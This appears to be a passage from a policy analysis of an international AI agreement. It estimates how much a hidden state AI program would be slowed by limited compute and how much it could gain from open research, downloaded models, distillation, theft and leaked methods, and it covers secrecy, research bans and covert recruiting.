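The most detailed estimate uses the AI Futures Model, which the group behind *Plan A* built to forecast when AI systems will take over AI research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the model's milestones. An automated coder could replace a company's entire coding staff. A superhuman AI researcher would also match the best people at choosing experiments and learning from them. Superintelligence would be much better than the best people at virtually every intellectual task. The group warns that data support only some of the model's settings and the rest are intuitive guesses.

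A 2026 extension of the model considers a company that suddenly loses nine-tenths of its R&D compute and cuts every use of it by the same proportion. How far the company falls behind depends on how one counts effective compute.

Suppose the company had already spent 100 units of compute on training. Dividing the 100 by ten would overstate the loss, because the company still has the models it trained. Leaving the 100 alone and multiplying it by the efficiency of the latest methods would understate the loss, because new methods don't improve old training runs. If methods became three times as efficient, the company would count as having 300 units even if it had trained nothing new.

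The extension avoids both mistakes by counting each unit of training at the efficiency of the methods in use when the company spent it:

dE/dt = T × S

Here E is the effective compute accumulated so far, T is the computing power now going into training, and S is the efficiency of current methods. When T falls to a tenth of its previous level, E at first grows at a tenth of its old rate. As S rises, each month of training adds more, and growth speeds up until E is growing as fast as S. Growth doesn't return to its old speed, because S rises more slowly with fewer experiments.

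### The slowdown formula

Two quantities determine how fast the methods improve. The first, a, is the elasticity of research effort to compute, or how strongly the pace of research depends on the number of chips. Interviews and polls of AI researchers suggest that with a tenth of the compute, their research would be about 2.5 times slower, which corresponds to an a of 0.4 (10^0.4 ≈ 2.5). The second, b, measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If b is 1, doubling the efficiency of the methods halves the rate at which the same effort improves them.

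To find the slowdown factor N for a cut by a factor of k, compare a developer that kept its chips with one that lost them, at the moment when each reaches the same capability:

1. Having fewer experiments makes the second developer's methods improve k^a times more slowly.
2. The second developer has reached the same effective compute with much less training, so its methods must be better. Once growth has settled down, they are k/N times as efficient as the first developer's.
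3. Better methods are harder to improve, which slows the second developer by a further factor of (k/N)^b.
4. Together these give N = k^a × (k/N)^b, and solving for N gives N = k^((a+b)/(1+b)).

If improvements never get harder to find, b is zero and the slowdown is k^a, which is 2.5 for a tenfold cut with today's elasticity. If they get harder extremely quickly, better methods can't make up for missing chips, and a tenfold cut makes progress ten times slower. The table shows some values in between.

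| How fast ideas get harder to find (b) | Slowdown from a tenfold cut if a = 0.4 | Slowdown from a tenfold cut if a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 8.4 |

The higher value of *a* may be more realistic once AI systems do most of the research, because labor is then plentiful and the supply of chips for experiments limits progress.

Simulations with many different settings gave a median slowdown of about 6 times for a tenfold cut in compute, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The capability level at which the cut happens makes little difference. With the median settings, the slowdown stays between 5.2 and 6 times, and it is about 5 times if the cut comes two years before the automated coder. Most of the uncertainty comes from disagreement about how fast methods are improving now. In an online debate, one participant guessed that ten times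 the compute would make fully automated research about eight times as fast, which is at the upper end of the 80% interval.

Both developers in the comparison have a fixed number of chips. A real company operating openly would keep buying more, so a hidden program would fall behind it by more than the factor of 6.

Other simplifications partly offset each other. The model treats training as one continuous run, but developers sometimes have to start again from scratch to use a new design, which delays a program with few chips much more. On the other hand, a real program could protect its most important use of chips instead of cutting every use equally.

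### From a tenfold cut to a 200-fold cut

The hidden program in the *Plan A* scenario has 500,000 H100e, while open AI research and development uses about 100 million, 200 times as much. If a tenfold cut in compute slows progress by a factor of 6, the exponent in the formula is about 0.78. Raising 200 to that power gives about 60, so the program would need about 60 years to match one year of open development. The table applies the same method to other cases, but only its first row comes from simulations.

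| Size of cut | Example | Central slowdown | Range implied by the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | The simulated case | 6 | 3.5 to 8 |
| 20-fold | 500,000 H100e instead of 10 million | 10 | 5 to 15 |
| 33-fold | 3 million H100e instead of 100 million | 15 | 7 to 24 |
| 200-fold | 500,000 H100e instead of 100 million | 60 | 18 to 120 |

The figure of 60 is much less reliable than the figure of 6. It is correct only if the elasticity stays the same down to 1/200 of the chips, which nobody has established. The elasticity may not stay the same today even for a tenfold cut. The polled researchers only imagined losing most of their compute, and their answers are a weak basis for predicting what they would do after losing 99.5% of it.

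The assumption of a constant elasticity could fail for large losses of compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a standard economic model in which labor and compute can only partly replace each other. If compute stays fixed, even unlimited AI labor speeds up software progress at most about 30-fold. The same formula can be applied to a loss of compute. If labor stays fixed and counts equally with compute, a tenfold cut in compute reduces research effort 3.6-fold and a 200-fold cut reduces it 28-fold, whereas with a constant elasticity the larger cut would reduce it only 19-fold. Losing the last few chips may therefore slow research more than losing the first few. But researchers would presumably drop their least useful experiments first and learn to manage with smaller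 ones, and nobody knows how much of the loss that would offset.

The 200-fold comparison also overstates the covert penalty, because the 100 million H100e belong to all declared developers together. If the state running the hidden program could have used 10 million in the open, hiding would cut its compute 20-fold and slow it about 10-fold. The program could still be 60 times slower than the whole industry would be as a single project.

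These figures are roughly compatible with the estimate in *Introducing Plan A* that a hidden program with 3 million H100e would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence. The AI Futures Project puts superintelligence in 2030 if there is no deal, about a year after the deal in its scenario. With progress slowed about 15-fold, the hidden program would need about 15 years to do that year's work. The same group produced both estimates, so their agreement is a check on the arithmetic rather than independent support. Methods leaking from the open frontier would shorten the time.

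### A forecast based on the length of tasks

A second model starts from a different measure of progress, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, defines a task's length as the time it takes skilled people. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. Between 2019 and 2025, the longest time horizon doubled every seven months.

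In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker noticed that OpenAI's R&D compute had grown at nearly the same rate as the time horizon. They assumed that the time horizon depends on training compute and methods, and that methods improve only through experiments, which also use compute. Under these assumptions, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

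The researchers tested part of this theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members used similar methods but different amounts of compute. The theory predicts that each doubling of compute should multiply the time horizon by about the same factor. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after a correction for models trained on an inefficient mix of size and data. The researchers don't consider this decisive, because it covers only two families and the largest models did slightly worse than the line predicts.

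Under OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model projects that AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. It would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than the old trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the work toward them happens after the slowdown. Delays would grow further if longer tasks require disproportionately more compute, as results from the largest AI models may indicate. For example, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability would increase from two years to seven.

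The researchers didn't study hidden programs, but their model can be used to estimate how far behind one would fall. Suppose a hidden program had a tenth of an open developer's compute but, like the open developer, doubled it every seven months. It would repeat the open developer's progress about two years later, because compute takes that long to grow tenfold at this rate. Even with 1/200 of the compute, it would be only four and a half years behind. If its compute grew by just 10% a year, its time horizon would eventually also grow by about 10% a year and take seven years to double instead of seven months. The program would do better than this at first, because its methods would keep improving for a while after its compute growth slowed.

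In this model, being unable to add chips sets a hidden program back the most. Tracking new chip production is therefore more valuable than it would seem from the number of chips hidden on the first day.

The two models treat automated researchers differently. In the AI Futures Model, better AI speeds up research even when the number of chips is fixed, so a slow program can eventually accelerate. This can't happen in the time-horizon model, where compute is the only input to research. In a check that also counted human staff as an input, halving the growth of compute slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That check supports the forecast for the next few years of ordinary research. It does not cover a hidden program that already has AI systems able to run the research themselves, which is the case that matters most for an agreement.

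### How fast methods are improving

Estimates of algorithmic progress range from under twofold to about 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found that algorithms improved two- to sixfold a year, while the compute used to train the largest models grew about fivefold a year.

The low estimates leave out some sources of progress. Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds progress of about 1.6-fold a year when the training data and model size stay the same. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested individual inventions on small models, and its results imply about 2.2-fold a year at the scale of large training runs. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price companies charge for a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold after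 excluding the effects of cheaper hardware and competition.

Higher estimates come from comparing finished models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones with less training compute. The median reduction was tenfold a year, but individual cases ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the researchers call the method quite unreliable. Anson Ho reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and also estimated a tenfold reduction a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold.

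MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls after one developer has reached it. Its figures are the highest, at 16-fold or 60-fold per year depending on how one averages the data. Its overall expectation for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Later developers have an easier job because they know the level can be reached and can train on the output of stronger models.

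The last column of the table shows how long the hidden program would take, at each rate, to make up for having 200 times fewer chips and match what the open developers could do at the start.

| Source | Improvement per year | What it measures | Years to make up for a 200-fold shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | Methods alone, with data and model size fixed | 11 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2-fold | Individual inventions, extrapolated to large runs | 7 |
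| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | Cost of running models | 5 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | Compute needed for tasks of a given length | 4 |
| Ho | 10-fold | Best guess for all training | 2.3 |
| MIRI | 20-fold | Catching up with existing models | 1.8 |

These times assume that methods keep improving at today's pace and that the hidden program gets every improvement. A program that had to make its own discoveries with 1/200 of the chips would take far longer. The catch-up rate is especially misleading for a program trying to pass the frontier, because such a program would have no stronger model to learn from.

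A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* pointed out that its estimated yearly rate ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold depending on the level of capability. The critic first blamed two inefficient models, but withdrew that point when removing them lowered the higher average only to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The critic still thought the method exaggerated progress, because newer models get more preparation for the tests and do more of their computing while answering, which an estimate of training compute leaves out. The critic and the author agreed that threefold a year was too low for catching up.

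Ho doubts that clever algorithms explain most of the gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart. If progress had been tenfold each year, the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Better training data probably account for much of the difference. Companies now filter their data carefully, generate more with other models and spend billions of dollars on it.

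Some methods also work better at large scale. In the experiments Ho describes, at 10¹⁵ FLOP, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design it replaced. With 30 times as much compute, it was 26 times as efficient as the LSTM. Some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may therefore come from using a few old ideas in ever larger runs. A hidden program whose runs can't grow would miss that progress.

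Faster algorithmic progress also suggests that a hidden program would lose less by having few chips. If researchers improve methods tenfold a year with today's effort, improvements probably don't get harder very quickly, which means a low value of b and a smaller slowdown factor.

### Why the starting date matters so much

A slowdown factor multiplies the time the remaining work would take. If an open developer were ten years from a dangerous capability, a factor of 6 would add 50 years for a hidden program, but it would add only ten months if the open developer were two months away.

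In the AI Futures Model, halting compute growth later can cause a much shorter delay, because less work remains. With Kokotajlo's preferred settings, the automated coder arrives in 2030 and superintelligence 1.33 years later. If compute stopped growing at the start of 2027, the automated coder would not arrive until 2039. If compute stopped growing at the start of 2029, the coder would arrive in March 2031 and superintelligence about four years after that.

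These dates assume that a developer keeps all its chips. A hidden program that also lost nine-tenths of them would take five or six times as long. Starting in 2029, it would need 11 to 13 years to reach the automated coder instead of 2.2. Starting in 2027, it would need about 60 years instead of 12. On these numbers, beginning an agreement two years earlier would delay a hidden program more than finding four-fifths of its chips, which would multiply the time by only about 3.5. The comparison relies on one set of guesses, but the advantage of starting early is large enough to hold even if those guesses are fairly far off.

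How far a hidden program would fall behind also depends on the models it starts with. A state that kept a copy of its best company's model would keep the benefit of all the effective compute that went into it, and could continue training from there. A program without such a model would first have to repeat that work with far fewer chips.

Progress might also accelerate once AI systems can do the research. In the fastest simulations of the AI Futures Model, AI systems get better at choosing experiments, which helps them improve themselves, so each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without extra chips. A hidden program that started after that point would still be slower than an open one, but it could finish within a few years. Simulations of attacks on data centers, using a related framework, showed a similar pattern. Destroying 90% of the leading company's compute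 and damaging the chip supply delayed superintelligence by about 7.5 years if done early, but by only six months if the final training run was nearly complete.

In a July 2026 report included in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, however, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results could hold back automated research, even with millions of virtual researchers. This would slow an open developer with millions of them more than a hidden program with thousands, so it could narrow the gap between the two. It would also give other countries more time to notice the hidden program.

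### Could a new method make chips matter much less?

The slowdown estimates assume that research will keep depending on compute roughly as it does today. The critic of *Plan A* who expects a far more efficient method to appear implicitly rejects this assumption, and the history of the field gives that view some support.

According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, inventions since the LSTM had made training about 3,360 times as efficient by 2023. Rebalancing model size against the amount of data accounts for a factor of 3.7, and a group of smaller inventions for 2.6. That leaves about 350 for the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Scher and colleagues cite a much lower estimate of sevenfold for the switch, but the benefit depends on scale. At a factor of 350, this one change in design would more than make up for the 200-fold shortage of chips in the *Plan A* scenario. If a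 hidden program obtained another such method, it could match what open developers had been able to do before the method was discovered.

The usual reply is that only developers with a lot of compute can find and use such methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* says a key question in the debate about intelligence explosions is whether the most important improvements show their value in small models or only in large ones. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, was modest in small experiments. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A team that can't run large tests will have trouble telling which ideas work at large scale.

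This reply is convincing for a program with a few hundred chips but less so for one with 500,000 H100e, almost half as many as the largest data center had in 2026. Such a program would be tiny compared with the industry of 2029, but it could run tests as large as many that companies run today.

Ho writes that a developer with a fixed number of chips would benefit from finding either one method that scales extremely well or many smaller improvements that work at any scale. Ho suspects both are hard to find, because otherwise somebody would probably have found them, but admits that very capable AI systems doing research might find what people haven't. Improvements in data might be easier, because building better practice problems for a model takes skill and effort but may not need enormous training runs.

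If AI research becomes fully automated, Ho roughly estimates a 15% chance that software efficiency improves 100,000-fold within a year. At that speed, better software would make up for a 200-fold shortage in less than six months. The estimate is for a leading developer with plenty of chips, so the chance should be lower for a hidden program working alone.

Under the formula, with an elasticity of 0.7 and a b of 0.3, a 200-fold cut makes a program about 59 times slower. If new methods let researchers make discoveries with very few experiments and the elasticity fell to 0.1, the same cut would make it only about five times slower. The program would then be moving 12 times as fast as inspectors had planned for, even if they had found every chip they expected to find.

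## What a hidden program can take from open research and open models

A hidden program with 1/200 of the industry's research chips might need decades to discover by itself what the industry learns in a year. If the industry publishes what it learns, the program can skip most of that work. Declared developers then pay for the experiments, including the many that fail, and the hidden team reads the results without contributing anything.

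A hidden team can also download finished models, train its own model on a stronger model's answers, or steal a company's files. Each replaces a different part of the work, but none supplies chips.

### Papers and code

A good paper saves a hidden team most of the trial and error behind a method, and testing the method often takes few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an estimate that about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s provide.

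The *Plan A* scenario notes that new model designs and training algorithms spread easily, while huge collections of practice problems, software tuned to particular chips, and methods that help only at large scale do not. A hidden team that reads about a company's practice problems still has to build its own.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, calls better algorithms "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter export controls, so it has an interest in this view, but the point about multiplying is sound. A published method that doubles the efficiency of training doubles it for everybody, so a hidden program with 1/200 of the chips still has 1/200 of the effective training compute. But the method does bring the program closer to any fixed level of capability, including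 one that an agreement was meant to keep out of reach.

### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far these models trail the best proprietary ones. For each open model, it finds the first day a publicly available proprietary model scored at least as high on a common index.

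On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot. It was 93 days behind, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score on September 1. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grew because no better open model appeared. Earlier leading open models trailed by similar amounts at release, such as 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

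Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Its earlier estimate was three months.

These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, a somewhat older analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

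The fewer chips a hidden program has, the more time it saves by downloading a model instead of training one. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. The table shows how long a program would take to repeat that run if its chips worked at 40% of their rated speed and slow connections caused no delay.

| Hidden chips | Time to repeat the training of Kimi K2.5 |
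|---|---|
| 16 H100e | 29 years |
| 1,000 H100e | 170 days |
| 10,000 H100e | 17 days |
| 500,000 H100e | 8 hours |

Downloading a model would therefore save a very small program decades of computing and the program in the *Plan A* scenario about eight hours. Both would also skip the data preparation and failed experiments that came before the training run, and avoiding that work could easily matter more to the larger program than the eight hours.

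### Going beyond the download

问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro from the earlier Kimi K3 by changing some of the layers and applying large-scale reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas. A hidden program could do much the same with a downloaded model. It would then skip pretraining, the stage that slow links between sites hinder most, but it would need its own chips and practice problems for the reinforcement learning.

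The more capable a system the program wants to build, the less a downloaded model helps. If a dangerous capability takes ten times the effective compute that went into the downloaded model, the download supplies 10% of the total and the program has to supply the other 90%. If it takes 100 times as much, the download supplies 1%. The download may supply even less than this, because a program that wants a much larger model or a new design may have to restart pretraining from scratch.

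Running the best open models is also getting harder for very small sites. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1,400 gigabytes even when heavily compressed, according to 问舟. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave undeclared, have 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. A site that small would have to compress the model further, run it more slowly from ordinary memory or share the work with another site. A site with 10,000 chips could run many copies of the model.

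According to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), companies with closed models could keep training them on feedback from their users, and developers of open-weight models may struggle to match the result. A hidden program would be worse off than either group because it has no public users, and the open models it downloads may increasingly lack these improvements.

### Learning from another model's answers

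Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model can write thousands of worked solutions, so the developer doesn't have to pay experts for them or wait for its own model to find them by trial and error.

Anthropic says Chinese companies have stayed close to the American frontier partly through large-scale distillation of American models. It estimated in May 2026 that the United States was at least several months ahead and could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and closing gaps in export controls. The estimate covers both measures together, so it doesn't show how much of the longer lead would come from stopping distillation.

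The Chinese columnist 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, disputes that Chinese models depend on distillation. Moonshot has said that Kimi K3 improved mainly because of original changes to its design. 佘 adds that the company released a better model, K3.1 Pro, after American companies had strengthened their defenses against distillation. This is some evidence that Moonshot can make progress without distillation, but it could have collected useful outputs from American models before the defenses were strengthened. Both sides accept that distillation is better for catching up than for taking the lead, because a student model has no examples of things its teacher can't do.

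Large-scale distillation from a company's service could also expose a hidden program, because it requires accounts, payments and a great many queries, and American companies and security agencies already look for that pattern. The program could distill an open-weight model on its own chips without anyone noticing, but the model it learned from would be several months behind the frontier.

### Theft

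Stealing the weights of an unreleased model would eliminate the lag on the day of the theft. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* says that companies' security would probably not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Methods are even harder to protect than weights, because an employee can memorize an important idea but not a trillion numbers.

*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered an alleged spy, whom the FBI has since arrested. The allegation is still unproven, and we can't learn from an arrest about thefts that went unnoticed.

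If open developers keep advancing, a hidden program that relies on a stolen model has to steal again or fall behind. But if an agreement freezes frontier development, a single theft just before the freeze gives the program the best starting point anyone has, and it can improve the model while everyone else has stopped.

### How much would leak under an agreement

An agreement could change how much information gets out. The AI Futures Project considered three arrangements for *Plan A*:

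- **Total research transparency** makes nearly all code, methods and experiments public. Weights and some data stay inside guarded data centers.
- **Filtered transparency** keeps researchers and auditors inside a secure boundary and publishes redacted reports. Researchers can go home, and take ideas with them.
- **Algorithmic security** keeps the researchers and auditors on site, with almost no communication to the outside.

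In 2026, one of the scenario's co-authors estimated how much AI capabilities progress would reach hidden programs in a usable form. The last column gives the co-author's estimate of how much safety-relevant information the wider world would have.

| Arrangement | Methods and data leaked | Weights leaked | Total progress leaked | Safety information available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
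| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The totals assume that half of all progress comes from better methods and data and half from training compute. A hidden program gets the first half by learning the methods and the second half only by stealing the weights that the training produced. The total is therefore half of the first column plus half of the second:

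- Total research transparency: 33.5% + 5% = 38.5%, given as 38%
- Filtered transparency: 23.5% + 0.5% = 24%
- Algorithmic security: 7% + 0.05%, or about 7%

The first column heading in the original table describes these shares as "defended", which must be a slip. If the heading were right, the arrangement that publishes everything would protect its methods best, and the totals would be wrong. A companion document by the same group labels the same three figures as shares leaked.

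The group calls the leak estimates very rough and says its members aren't security experts. The total also averages leaks of methods, which happen a little at a time, with theft of a model's weights, which gives the thief the whole model.

How much a hidden program gains from open work depends on how fast open methods improve. Suppose open methods become three times as efficient each year. Suppose also that a program which receives 67% of this progress improves its own methods by 3^0.67, or about 2.1-fold, a year. The next table shows the program's gain over ten years and compares it with the gain if regulators hold progress to 1.3-fold a year. It leaves out anything the program discovers by itself.

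| Arrangement | Ten-year gain from leaks if methods improve 3-fold a year | Ten-year gain if they improve 1.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 1,600-fold | 6-fold |
| Filtered transparency | 175-fold | 3-fold |
| Algorithmic security | 5-fold | 1.4-fold |

If all methods were published, ten years of progress at the faster rate would far more than make up for a 200-fold shortage of chips, measured against what open developers could do at the start, while ten years at the slower rate would fall far short. Slowing progress in methods therefore protects an agreement better than keeping the methods secret, unless the secrecy is nearly perfect.

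### Why publish anything?

The AI Futures Project recommends total research transparency, even though it leaks the most, because the group worries more about bad regulation than about hidden programs. Compared with filtered transparency, total transparency raises the share of progress that leaks by 14 percentage points and the share of safety information available to outsiders by 50 percentage points.

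Ajeya Cotra, who works at the testing organization METR, describes on the blog Planned Obsolescence what it is like to assess AI companies without such openness. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to justify each question in advance and couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss them. A friend of Cotra's compared this to auditing a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints.

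With full publication, researchers at rival companies could point out a dangerous practice as soon as they saw it. Cotra acknowledges that companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China.

Publication may also weaken the motive to race, because a company has less reason to spend heavily on a risky new method if its competitors can copy it immediately. One commenter on *Plan A* thought it overestimated this effect, since the first company to use a method still gains something. Openness also discourages safety research, because companies can free-ride on one another's safety work. *Plan A* suggests subsidizing that work heavily, or letting a company that invents a safety technique deploy stronger models for a while.

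None of this changes the incentives of a hidden program, which was never going to share its results. The AI Futures Project describes a scenario set in 2031, in which a Chinese company gets promising early results on AI that keeps learning on the job from small amounts of data. Because of the publication rules, companies and nonprofits around the world quickly notice and start arguing about whether to continue. If governments then ban the method, declared developers have to stop. A hidden team would have read the same results, and the AI Futures Project accepts that they could not be taken back.

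Old open-weight models increase what a hidden program can gain from published research. The commenter who doubted that publication would do much to weaken the race also objected that researchers might publish a technique that makes models already on people's computers dangerous. A hidden program could then download a model for free and would need only enough chips to apply the technique to it.

### More chips instead of better methods

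*Plan A* tries to keep the benefits of publishing by leaving a hidden program less that is worth copying. It would have declared developers progress mainly by adding chips instead of inventing new methods. They could also use some of the extra compute for safer but less efficient designs.

The leakage formula shows why this could work. If four-fifths of progress came from compute instead of half, the total leaked under full transparency would fall from 38% to about 21%. Stolen weights would account for 8 of those 21 points, so guarding them would matter more. The group would limit all data leaving a research data center to about one megabyte a second and copy that data to a public database. At that rate, smuggling out a compressed model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take 16 days using the whole connection, and over four years using 1% of it.

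The main objection to building up chips is the "dry tinder" problem, that the extra chips could fuel a race if the deal collapsed. The co-author who made the leakage estimates puts the chance that the deal collapses or seriously declines within ten years at about 50%, and the chance that a hidden program overtakes the declared developers, or is on course to, at about 20%. On those figures, building up chips to weaken hidden programs makes the more likely problem worse.

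Under the plan that the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction, the United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, where it couldn't defend them from China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal failed, each side would destroy its chips rather than let the other seize them, and both would return to smaller agreed reserves. Both governments would have to place their most valuable machines within a rival's reach and then destroy them on schedule during a crisis. One critic complained that the plan has no procedure for settling smaller disputes before the two sides start destroying chips.

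Some participants in the discussion would do the opposite and restrict the supply of chips while methods improve slowly. That would leave less hardware for a race, and one participant thought it could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. But a hidden program's chips would then be a larger share of the world's total, as one of the scenario's authors noted about a more extreme proposal to dismantle the chip industry. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips hardly matters when declared developers have hundreds of millions, but it might matter a great deal when they have very few.

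### Restricting the research itself

If neither secrecy nor extra chips is enough, governments could ban some of the research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes several ways to enforce a ban at organizations that inspectors know about, though it doesn't settle which topics to ban. Researchers could register their plans before starting and submit results for review before publishing. Automated tools could search companies' code for forbidden work.

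American law has precedents for restricting publication. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapon design secret by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government stop publication of sensitive patent applications. AI would be harder to control this way because computer scientists often share their code publicly while still working on it.

A ban could greatly reduce the published research available to a hidden program. The same paper gives an informal guess that worldwide effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level once the work is a crime, if people believe that governments will enforce the law. Governments could also have companies protect their existing methods and data. That would delay a hidden program at first, but governments couldn't remain confident that the program hadn't made the same discoveries itself.

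Restrictions on research would mainly burden people who were doing nothing wrong. Nobody can reliably predict which research will advance AI, so cautious reviewers would block harmless work along with dangerous work. The paper's stricter options include monitoring software on researchers' computers and secure offices where they can't bring their own phones. The paper gives tens of thousands as a reasonable estimate of the number of relevant researchers, but its rough range runs from thousands to tens of millions, with every software engineer included at the top. According to the paper, governments could use such powers for political repression, surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. Records of what researchers are working on could also leak, which would help a hidden program.

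These controls work best while AI research still depends on people, because a hidden program then needs skilled researchers as well as chips. Once a model can do the research itself, anyone with its weights and some unmonitored chips can continue the work in secret, whatever journals are allowed to publish. The paper therefore recommends that governments prevent the development of such models, and stop their weights from spreading if developers build them anyway.

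## Recruiting and keeping researchers in secret

The people running a hidden program have to find researchers without advertising and stop them from publishing. They also have to trust each researcher to stay silent for years, including after leaving.

### How many people it takes

The leading AI companies employ thousands of people. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). In March, OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 (Fortune, 2026). But many of these people develop or sell products, which a hidden program doesn't have to do.

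The lists of people credited with particular models are a better guide. Scher and colleagues collected six of them.

| Model | Developer | People listed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | Google | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 559 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 199 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 177 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 168 |

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff in total, and think the most important group numbers in the hundreds. They cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a range of hundreds to thousands of people, including experts in chip design and manufacturing.

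The lists may include people who helped only briefly and leave out the people who built the data centers. Still, three Chinese teams that produced strong models each listed fewer than 200 people. According to The Information, OpenAI had only 375 employees in February 2023, a month before it launched GPT-4.

A reasonable guess is that a hidden program needs 200 to 500 researchers and engineers. Running the machines could take more people than that. If 500,000 H100e were divided among 50 sites, each with 20 technicians and guards, the sites would employ 1,000 people, though most of them wouldn't need to know what the chips were doing.

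### What secrecy costs a research team

A recruiter can't approach most of the world's 5,000 specialists. A state would mainly consider its own citizens, and it would rule out those who have close foreign ties or are too well known to disappear quietly. Anyone who turned the job down would still know about it. Candidates would also have reason to be suspicious if investigators posed as recruiters to catch researchers willing to break the rules, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes.

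Pay is a smaller problem for a government. Anthropic's personnel expenses were $3.15 billion in the first half of 2026, or more than $1 million a year per employee. Matching that for 500 people would cost roughly $600 million a year, far less than the chips would cost. An agreement that closed frontier projects would also leave many researchers looking for work. But a hidden program can't offer valuable shares, and its staff would have to explain any sudden wealth.

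An American top-secret clearance often takes many months, and a program with more to hide would probably vet people at least as carefully. Anthropic, by contrast, grew from 85 to 300 staff in 2023. A hidden program could start with people who already have clearances, but few of them will have trained a frontier model.

Researchers who can't publish lose the usual way of showing future employers what they can do. Their silence can also attract attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin about it. Silence would be a weaker clue in AI, since many researchers at leading companies already publish little.

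Travel involves a similar trade-off, because researchers pick up ideas at conferences but could defect on any trip abroad. People who resign also remain a risk. If a program of 500 people replaces a tenth of them every year, 1,000 people will know the secret after ten years.

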